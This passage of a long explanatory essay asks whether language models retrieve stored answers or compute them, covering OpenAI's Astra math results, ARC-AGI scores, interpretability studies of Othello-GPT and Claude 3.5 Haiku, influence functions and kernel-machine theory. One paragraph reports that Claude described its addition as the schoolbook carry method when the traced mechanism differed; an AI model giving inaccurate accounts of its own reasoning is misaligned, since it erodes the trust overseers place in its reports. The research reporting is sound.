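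Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

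*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool, OSVerify, that later found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

Reviewers have had longer to study ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments and found no confirmed error in a main result. One reviewer thought parts of one proof were too compressed to verify. Another reported an error that arose because software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF. At least one of the ten results would follow from a stronger theorem claimed in a later paper.

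So a fair number of these results are probably both correct and new. It is harder to say how new the ideas behind them are, and two of the August results are the best evidence for the retrieval view. One is about packing balls in spaces of many dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller says this result depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI's paper had presented the argument as its own. The other result showed that some groups (a kind of algebraic object) can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

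### Stored methods and a proof checker

Someone who holds the retrieval view can accept all of these theorems and say that the model has stored thousands of proof techniques and recombines them until a combination passes the check. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* similarly describes models searching a huge space of ideas while proof software checks the answers. It also criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing how many attempts failed.

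A checker does make luck more useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. But if p is one in ten billion, as it is for a program that guesses its way through ten steps with ten options each, even a million attempts have only a 0.01 percent chance. The checker can pick out a good proof only if the model is likely enough to write one, so the reply is incomplete without an explanation of why p is so high.

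The repeated attempts at Erdős problems give some idea of p. Astra solved number 74, a problem about coloring graphs, in six attempts out of six, and number 126 in four out of four. It solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in one attempt out of three. It completed 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none. Luck may well have mattered for the Erdős–Sós conjecture, but it can't easily explain ten successes out of ten on the first two problems. But each attempt could include many hours of trial and error, so these figures don't rule out a long search within an attempt.

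The average result in the October manuscripts took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues think this rules out thousands of agents working on each problem. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

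Mathematicians also combine stored methods and discard what fails, which is a deeper difficulty for the reply. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom built his website partly because he wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős never knew could solve Erdős's more obscure problems. Nobody would call a person who applied known methods to old questions in this way a lookup table. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small tweak that everyone had missed. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the result on groups, called OpenAI's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

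Similarly, the most striking claim in the October release is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and earlier mathematicians could exclude them only from a thin, narrowing region. The paper proves the result and includes a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and they rate its originality as perhaps "nothing much". Yet they also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who says no one imagined anybody would prove this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If combining known methods can produce such a theorem, then being able only to combine known methods puts no obvious limit on what a model can prove.

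The models still differ from mathematicians. A careful mathematician would have cited Miller's 2016 paper. Mathematicians also choose their questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt's remark that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often harder than proving it. Their benchmark supplies the questions, so it can't test this ability. The October release might provide some evidence, because several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the more specialized problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

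The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of whether a system can invent methods as well as use them. His "AlphaZero Test", described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), would give a theorem prover only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture and ask it to prove or disprove the conjecture without any outside data or theory. Success would be very hard to describe as retrieval. Failure would mean less, because Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on a large body of theory that other people had built.

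### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn a skill

The researcher François Chollet tried to design tasks for which stored knowledge would be little help to anyone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. A developer can produce almost any amount of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, so a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. By that standard, Astra's proofs are hard to interpret because its training included an enormous amount of mathematics.

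His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. In a typical early puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids. The first grid in each pair has green outlines on a black background. The second is the same except that every closed outline is filled with yellow, while outlines with a gap stay black inside. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. Most people see the rule within seconds. Since each puzzle has its own rule, a stored list of answers to old puzzles doesn't help with a new one.

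The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the pairs of grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, people can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

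The foundation also reported 99.9 percent for Astra on the same day, using a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, records earlier moves and passes on the model's actions. The 62.7 percent comes from the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The 99.9 percent comes from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.50 from March, because both the model and the harness changed. If the added features are general ones, the gap between Astra's two scores suggests that many of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track of the game, not from an inability to work out the rules.

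Training on similar games could explain part of the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent. The test games aren't public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized their solutions, but a developer can write other games in the same style and use them for reinforcement learning. As on the reasoning benchmark that Spiesberger and colleagues studied, this training could have raised Astra's score on games it had never seen. The score alone can't show whether it did.

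Such practice wouldn't mean the player was retrieving answers, because it would still have to discover each game's rules while playing. It would carry over a way of exploring, such as trying each control once and watching what changes. But Chollet's definition discounts skill that comes from heavy practice, so by that measure the March score is the more informative of the two scores, because developers had little chance to prepare for the new format. The first scores on the next unfamiliar kind of puzzle would show whether newer models have become better at learning or only better at these games.

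## Do trained models compute any answers internally?

Even a high score on an unfamiliar game can't show how a model got its answers, because two systems can reach the same answer by different methods. To find out, researchers can look inside the model. They can examine a neural network far more thoroughly than a person, since they can record and change any number it computes.

Researchers usually work in two steps. First, they look for a piece of information in the model's activations, which are the outputs of its units while it processes an input. A common tool is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict the information from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Second, the researchers alter the activations that carry the information and check whether the output changes to match. Similarly, a pupil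 adding 27 and 35 might write a small 1 above the tens column. If someone secretly changes it to a 2 and she answers 72 instead of 62, she was using the written digit to work out her answer.

### Othello-GPT's internal board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) went on to take both steps in *Emergent World Representations*, which reports the Othello experiment that Yetman cites against the lookup table. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but does not directly show the current color of each disc.

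The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It was trained only on lists of moves, yet its moves were almost always legal, even when Li and colleagues withheld from training every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Some withheld games reach board positions that also occur in the training games, but a table of move sequences could not have used this overlap because it would not record positions.

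To test whether the model represents the board internally, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7 percent of the squares. Because a powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, they also tried the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. That probe misclassified 26.2 percent of the squares at the same layer, so most of the information the original probe used came from training.

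Next, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and let the model continue. In 1,000 test cases, its predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the edited board, versus 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited boards were positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average was 0.06 errors. No training game could have contained those positions, so the model must have been working out its moves from the internal board.

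The first probes had to be fairly complex, which left open whether the model stored the board in a form it could easily use. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the same trained model with a simple linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the totals. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Nanda's team had the probe classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The probe then read the board almost perfectly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned the layout of the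 board.

### Local rules or one algorithm?

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board, but not how it gets from the moves to the board or from the board to a legal move. An interim report posted on LessWrong in 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggests that the model applies many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player moves on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

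Other units detect patterns that make a move legal. For example, a move on an empty G1 is legal if F1 holds an opponent's disc and E1 holds one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, and the researchers found that units in three of the layers detect 75.2 percent of them almost perfectly. Some units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

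A list of 1,036 patterns is a kind of table, but its entries describe parts of boards, and the model has to work out the current board before it can use them. The entry for G1 then applies in any game, including games nobody has played.

The report's "bag of heuristics" is the researchers' best guess, and they couldn't rule out that the model had also learned a single compact algorithm. The contrast between the two may also be less sharp than it sounds. One reader replied that a standard circuit for adding numbers in parallel also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks when examined piece by piece. Another pointed out that the obvious way to track the board is one move at a time, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has only eight layers.

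Still, local rules could explain why Othello-GPT makes rare mistakes that a short conventional program would never make. Nanda and colleagues also found that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules may be enough.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Othello-GPT learned a single game, so it can't show that general-purpose models work similarly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to build a more readable "replacement model" that approximates the original. Its 30 million features replace much of the original's internal computation, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The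 researchers traced which features influenced which, then tested their findings by changing activations in Claude itself.

When Claude answers 36 + 59 in one step, two paths run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5".

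The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. The estimate only has to be within five of the true sum, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

When Claude adds two-digit numbers, it finds the last digit in a lookup table of one-digit sums, which it has memorized as most people have. That table needs 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000. A second path estimates the size of the sum, also from stored combinations, but of rough ranges instead of digits. Neither path contains the answer, and Claude gets it by combining their results, so the process as a whole is computation even though the digit table is retrieval.

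The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, which Claude could have learned to describe from arithmetic textbooks, but it isn't the method the researchers had traced.

Claude also uses the same table when nobody has asked it to add. In one text the researchers studied, Claude had to predict the year of an article cited from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active when Claude predicted the year. To check whether Claude had just memorized the citation, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is what we would expect if Claude was adding, but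 not if it had memorized the year. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it toward saying "9", but when other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the 4 + 5 features also feed the 9 into that multiplication.

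A model can combine stored facts in the same way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude uses a memorized association alongside the two-step computation.

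### From a stored table to a procedure

Nanda and colleagues trained a small network that first memorized answers, like a lookup table, and later learned a procedure for computing them. Beckmann and Queloz describe the experiment in detail. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers, and the network was trained on only some of them.

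At first, the network memorized its training examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It happened only when training penalized large weights, which makes a network less likely to keep a separate record of every example.

The researchers worked out the procedure the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, so that a becomes 2πka/113, where k sets how many times the circle wraps around. It adds two angles α and β with the standard identity

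cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. With one value of k, nearby answers score almost as well, so the network combines five values, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

To check this account, the researchers switched off the parts of the network that carry out the procedure and measured what the rest could do. Then they switched off the rest and tested those parts alone. They found that the procedure had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorized examples. The jump in accuracy came later, as training removed the memorized examples from the network.

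This is a very small network trained on one task, with a penalty chosen to discourage memorization. *Assign and Add* (2026) traced modular addition to particular parts of a small transformer's second layer, and found evidence that the same parts add both plain numbers and numbers assigned to variables. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified account of how full-sized models do arithmetic.

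### Which training documents influence an answer?

Another way to tell retrieval from computation is to check which training documents influence an answer. If a model retrieves the answer to a sum, documents that contain that answer should influence it most. If the model applies a method, documents that show the method should influence the answer, and the same documents should influence its answers to many different sums.

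*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions that involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. For every question, the researchers ranked 5 million documents from the training corpus by their influence on the answer.

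The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect instead:

influence of x = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

L(x) measures how badly the model predicts document x, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the weights would shift if x counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in the log-probability of the model's answer.

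For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For reasoning questions, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The researchers checked 20 arithmetic questions and found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample for at least 13 of them, but those documents had little influence.

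Documents that showed a method had much more influence. For slopes, a formula or code for (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, even though the numbers were different. Part of that correlation came from how the steps were laid out, but the correlation was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning.

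These estimates have several limits. The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus, so they could leave out rare documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, but they can't rule it out. The calculation also covers only some of the weights, leaves out the models' later fine-tuning and relies on many approximations. The models could already do the reasoning tasks with at least 80 percent accuracy. Contrary to expectations, the larger model's total influence was somewhat more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones.

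The findings are evidence against the claim that these models retrieve answers to simple sums. They are consistent with Yang and colleagues' proposal that models retrieve templates, since a formula for the slope is a template. But a model that takes a formula from its training and applies it correctly to new numbers is computing the answer.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that models can understand things to different degrees. They start from a common view among philosophers that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then match three kinds of understanding to three kinds of internal mechanism.

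The most basic kind of understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The second kind connects things into facts and tracks changes. Beckmann and Queloz attribute the facts mainly to the network's feed-forward layers, and they give Othello-GPT as an example of tracking changes. The third kind is a grasp of the principle behind many facts, as in the network that learned to add on a circle.

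They also consider the skeptical reply that a scientist can find jet streams in the state of a climate model, but nobody thinks the climate model understands jet streams. They answer that a simple probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's internal state, and that editing that state changes the model's moves. This is good evidence that the model represents the board. It won't persuade someone who, like Bender and Koller, ties understanding to communicative intent that the model understands the game, because that disagreement is about what "understanding" means.

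A more practical objection is that a few traced cases are weak evidence about the rest of a model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and even in those they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A critic can accept their findings about how Claude adds 36 and 59 and still suspect that it answers most legal questions by matching familiar phrases.

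Beckmann and Queloz largely accept the point. They describe a model as a "motley mix" in which memorized text, crude shortcuts and general procedures all run at once, with little central control. In one case they cite, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. A model can therefore contain the right procedure and still give the wrong answer, and even when its answer is right, another mechanism may have produced it.

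Merullo and colleagues separated the weights that matter for many different inputs from those that matter only for a few. When they removed the second group, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. If the model had reasoned by reciting, its reasoning should have declined too. This is evidence about the model's abilities on average, so researchers still have to trace a particular answer to find out whether the model computed it.

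## Does mathematics show that trained networks are memories of their examples?

Researchers can trace how a model produces only a few of its answers, and those may not be typical. A theorem could cover every trained network, and some mathematical results appear to support the view that networks work by retrieval. The best known implies that a network trained in the usual way answers by comparing each new input with its training examples. Others show that parts of a transformer have the same mathematical form as systems that store and recall patterns.

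### Predicting by similarity

A kernel machine keeps its training examples. Given a new input x, it measures how similar x is to each stored input xᵢ, multiplies each similarity by a stored coefficient aᵢ, and adds up the results:

output = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b.

The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar x and x′ are. It must be symmetric, meaning x is as similar to x′ as x′ is to x. Training usually sets only the coefficients and the constant b, while a person chooses the kernel in advance. The kNN-LM system works in a similar way, searching for the stored passages nearest to a prompt.

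Suppose a kernel machine has seen two examples of doubling, 1 → 2 and 3 → 6. A common kernel is K(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and shrinks quickly as they move apart. With coefficients of 2 and 6 and b = 0, the machine almost exactly reproduces both examples. At x = 2.5 the similarities are 0.105 and 0.779, so the output is

2 × 0.105 + 6 × 0.779 ≈ 4.88,

close to the correct 5. At x = 10 both similarities are practically zero, and so is the output, though the correct answer is 20.

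A kernel machine blends stored answers and fails when no stored example is close to the input, which is what critics suspect language models of doing. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) argues that someone can recover the machine's training data just by querying it.

### Domingos's derivation

Domingos (2020) argues in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that deep networks belong in this category too. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight slightly at each step in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the model's total error. Domingos asks how the output y for a new input x changes while the network trains on other inputs.

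1. If the steps are extremely small, each weight wⱼ changes at the rate dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ, where L is the loss.
2. By the chain rule, the output for x changes at the rate dy/dt = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt).
3. The loss is a sum over training examples. Let yᵢ be the output for example i, and let L′ᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with yᵢ. Then ∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ L′ᵢ(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ).
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives dy/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ).
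5. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives y = y₀ − Σᵢ ∫L′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, where y₀ is the untrained network's output for x.

Kₜ measures the overlap between two gradients. It is large when the weight changes that would raise the output for xᵢ would also raise the output for x. Domingos calls its total over training, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, the path kernel, because it depends on the path the weights took. He then multiplies and divides each term of the sum by this total, which gives

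y = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, with aᵢ = −∫L′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt and b = y₀.

This looks like a kernel machine, but its coefficients depend on the new input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine's coefficients are fixed before it receives any new input. Each coefficient aᵢ is an average weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), so an example that overlaps with x early in training, when errors are large, gets a large coefficient. The same example may get a small coefficient for another input.

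Domingos mentions this difference in a remark and says the coefficients still play a similar role. But the difference greatly limits what the formula can prove. If the coefficients may depend on x, we can write any function h(x) as a "kernel machine" with one example by setting a₁ = h(x)/K(x, x₁) wherever the kernel isn't zero. Since the general form doesn't rule out any function, an argument from Domingos's theorem has to use his much more specific recipe for the coefficients.

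The path kernel's measure of similarity between two inputs also depends on the other training examples. Each example helped determine the path of the weights, so removing one can change the similarity between two others.

### One example and one rule

A model with a single weight, y = wx, illustrates what the formula does and doesn't establish. The weight starts at w = 0, and we train the model on one example, the input 2 with the correct output 6. The gradient of y with respect to w is x, so the similarity between two inputs is their product, K(x, x′) = xx′.

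At each step, training adds (learning rate) × (error) × 2 to the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first steps are:

| Step | Weight before the step | Answer for x = 2 | Error | 0.1 × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 2.16 | 0.216 |
| All later steps | approaches 3 | approaches 6 | approaches 0 | 0.324 in total |

The last column adds up to 1.5, which is the coefficient for the stored example. For x = 5, the similarity to that example is 5 × 2 = 10, so the output is 10 × 1.5 = 15. Multiplying 5 by the trained weight, 3, also gives 15. So the same model is both a memory of one example and the rule "multiply by three".

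"Similarity" here has little to do with closeness. The input 1,000 has a similarity of 2,000 to the stored 2, while 2 has a similarity of only 4 to itself, so the model gets 1,000 right even though its only example is far away. If we replace this kernel with e^(−(x − x′)²) and store the same example with a coefficient of 6, the answer for x = 5 falls to about 0.0007. Both models are sums over one stored example. Whether such a sum behaves like a lookup or a rule depends on the kernel, because the kernel can do the computation.

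The kernel also contains an assumption about the task. The example 2 → 6 fits both "add four" and "multiply by three", but this model can only multiply, so for x = 5 it outputs 15 rather than the 9 that adding four would give.

The training example can't be recovered from the final weight alone, because training on 1 → 3 would also have ended at w = 3, with a coefficient of 3 and a similarity of 5. Domingos describes a network's weights as a superposition of the training examples. That is literally true here, but many different sets of examples can add up to the same weights.

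### Networks whose kernel stays fixed

In the one-weight model, the coefficient didn't depend on x because the kernel never changed during training. The kernel can also stay nearly constant in larger networks. Jacot and colleagues introduced the measure Kₜ for neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), two years before Domingos used it. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarizes their result, the kernel approaches a fixed one throughout training as the layers become infinitely wide. Each weight then changes very little, because the change in the network's output is spread across so many weights.

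If the kernel stays fixed during training, which researchers call lazy training, Kₜ comes out of the integral and the coefficients no longer depend on the new input. The network is then a kernel machine, apart from its starting output. If lazy training described language models, the case for retrieval would be much stronger, because the network's design would determine which texts count as similar before training began.

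But a network in this regime doesn't learn new features. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the fixed-kernel limit and concludes that it "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats lazy training as a theory of fixed features and says that the hidden features move substantially outside this regime.

Researchers can measure how much this matters by building one kernel machine from a network before training and another after. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) did so for a network that predicts a temperature, T_c, for different materials. By one measure, the error was 2.11 kelvin for the network, 2.24 for a kernel machine with the trained network's kernel, and 21.7 for one with the untrained network's kernel. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural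 networks* (2019) also found that the kernel from the end of training generalizes about as well as the network.

So a kernel machine can imitate these networks well, but only if the network is trained first to get the kernel. In the materials example, nearly all of the improvement came from changes in how the kernel measures similarity.

Even in an ordinary network, the kernel may eventually stabilize. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked it on ten training inputs while a vision transformer trained for 800 passes through the data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and very little after about 200. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that for sufficiently wide networks with transformer decoders, the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights. In that case,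 it makes sense to describe fine-tuning as adding examples to a kernel machine. But the kernel comes from pretraining, so this description doesn't explain what the model had already learned.

### An exact version for finite networks

Domingos's theorem assumes infinitely small training steps. Real training takes larger ones, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) showed in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the formula then has an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. (For linear models like y = wx the error is zero.)

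*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error. For each training step, it uses the training examples' gradients at the start of the step, but averages the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The resulting sum of kernel machines, one per training step, exactly reproduces the network's output.

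Merging all these machines into one requires constant coefficients throughout training. Bell and colleagues achieve this for classifiers, which choose among fixed categories, by counting the final conversion of scores into log-probabilities as part of the network. The loss derivative then depends only on the correct label. The model's errors still shrink as it learns, but this now affects the kernel instead of the coefficients. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, so they start the last layer's weights at zero.

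In a test on a small network that sorted artificial data into three classes, the formula matched the network to the limit of the computer's precision. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a close match required evaluating 200 points along each training step. With one point per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximation, the match was poor.

Their kernel behaved nothing like the one in the doubling example. The similarity between a test point and a training point did not correspond to the distance between them, and in most directions the network's predictions grew more confident farther from the training data. Bell and colleagues conclude that the kernel holds nearly all the information the network uses, because the coefficients are fixed. That agrees with the one-weight model, where the multiplication took place in the kernel.

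Computing one answer with the formula requires every training example and a saved copy of the weights from every training step, while running the network requires only its final weights. So the formula correctly describes how training produced the answer, but the trained network does not compute the formula's sum.

It is also unclear how far these theorems apply to language models. Predicting the next token is a classification task, and Bell and colleagues say their method covers training with small batches and adaptive step sizes. But Courtois and colleagues could not derive a matching theorem for Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

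### Memorizers and rule-followers under the same theorem

Domingos says his theorem helps explain why networks can fail when an input is far from every training example. The theorem also makes him doubt that deep learning discovers new representations of data. He thinks gradient descent only selects from features that the network's design has already defined.

Courtois and colleagues tested the first of these ideas. In one task, a network receives 64 positions, two of them marked, and must report whether the middle position lies between the marks. They trained it by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, the setting closest to the theorem's assumptions, and it answered correctly for all 2,016 possible inputs. Comparing raw inputs would not be enough to solve this task, because two inputs equally far from a third can need different answers.

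A harder task was to fill in a shape from its outline. Each position on a line of 128 is inside the shape if the number of marks up to that point is odd. A network with a suitable design learned this rule from 10,000 lines with 10 marks each, and its error on lines with 20 marks was 10⁻⁷. With more layers, the network learned a less accurate method, whose error rose to about 10⁻² on lines with 20 marks. A common image-processing network learned to fill two-dimensional shapes almost perfectly but failed on much more complicated ones.

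Courtois and colleagues take the failures as evidence for Domingos's interpretation, that a network only interpolates between known examples. This is hard to accept because some of their networks learned the rule. The theorem covers every network trained by gradient descent, including those, so it can't explain why the others failed. They are right that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will find the rule. The image-processing network also used a more complex training algorithm than the one in the theorem, so its failure is weak evidence about the theorem.

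Researchers can sometimes find the learned rule in the kernel. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a small network on addition modulo 29, a version of the clock arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues studied, then broke down the trained network's similarity measure for pairs of inputs into its strongest independent patterns. The first 56 matched waves in the separate numbers a and b, and the next 56 matched waves in their sum and difference. The second group scored 26.53 out of a possible 28 for matching the sum waves, compared with about 1.8 for random patterns.

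On the sum waves, 3 + 5 and 27 + 10 are identical, because both equal 8 modulo 29. The network's measure of similarity therefore already contained the addition. The match with these waves was weak before training and grew fastest around the time the network began to get unseen sums right. This counts against Domingos's suggestion that gradient descent only selects from ready-made features. The network's design defines the gradients as mathematical functions, but their values depend on the weights, and training changed them to fit the task. However, the waves in a and b were present before training, so he is partly right about this network.

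Even an actual kernel machine can learn the rule behind its examples. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes kernel machines that repeatedly adapt their similarity measure to the task. On modular arithmetic, their accuracy on unseen problems went from near zero to perfect. So even if a language model were strictly a kernel machine, it might still be able to compute.

### Attention as recall

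The other mathematical argument for retrieval concerns associative memory, a system that returns a stored pattern when given a partial or similar one. In the classical version, which John Hopfield described in 1982, each stored pattern is like the bottom of a valley. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) explains that a query starts on a slope and moves downhill to the nearest bottom, so the system completes a damaged pattern.

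Ramsauer and colleagues proposed a modern version in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020). It can store exponentially many patterns and usually needs only one step to retrieve one. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) gives the step as

new query = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

The columns of X are the stored patterns, and ξ is the query. Xᵀξ measures the query's overlap with each pattern. The softmax function turns these overlaps into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β puts more of the weight on the best match. Multiplying X by these weights gives a weighted average of the patterns.

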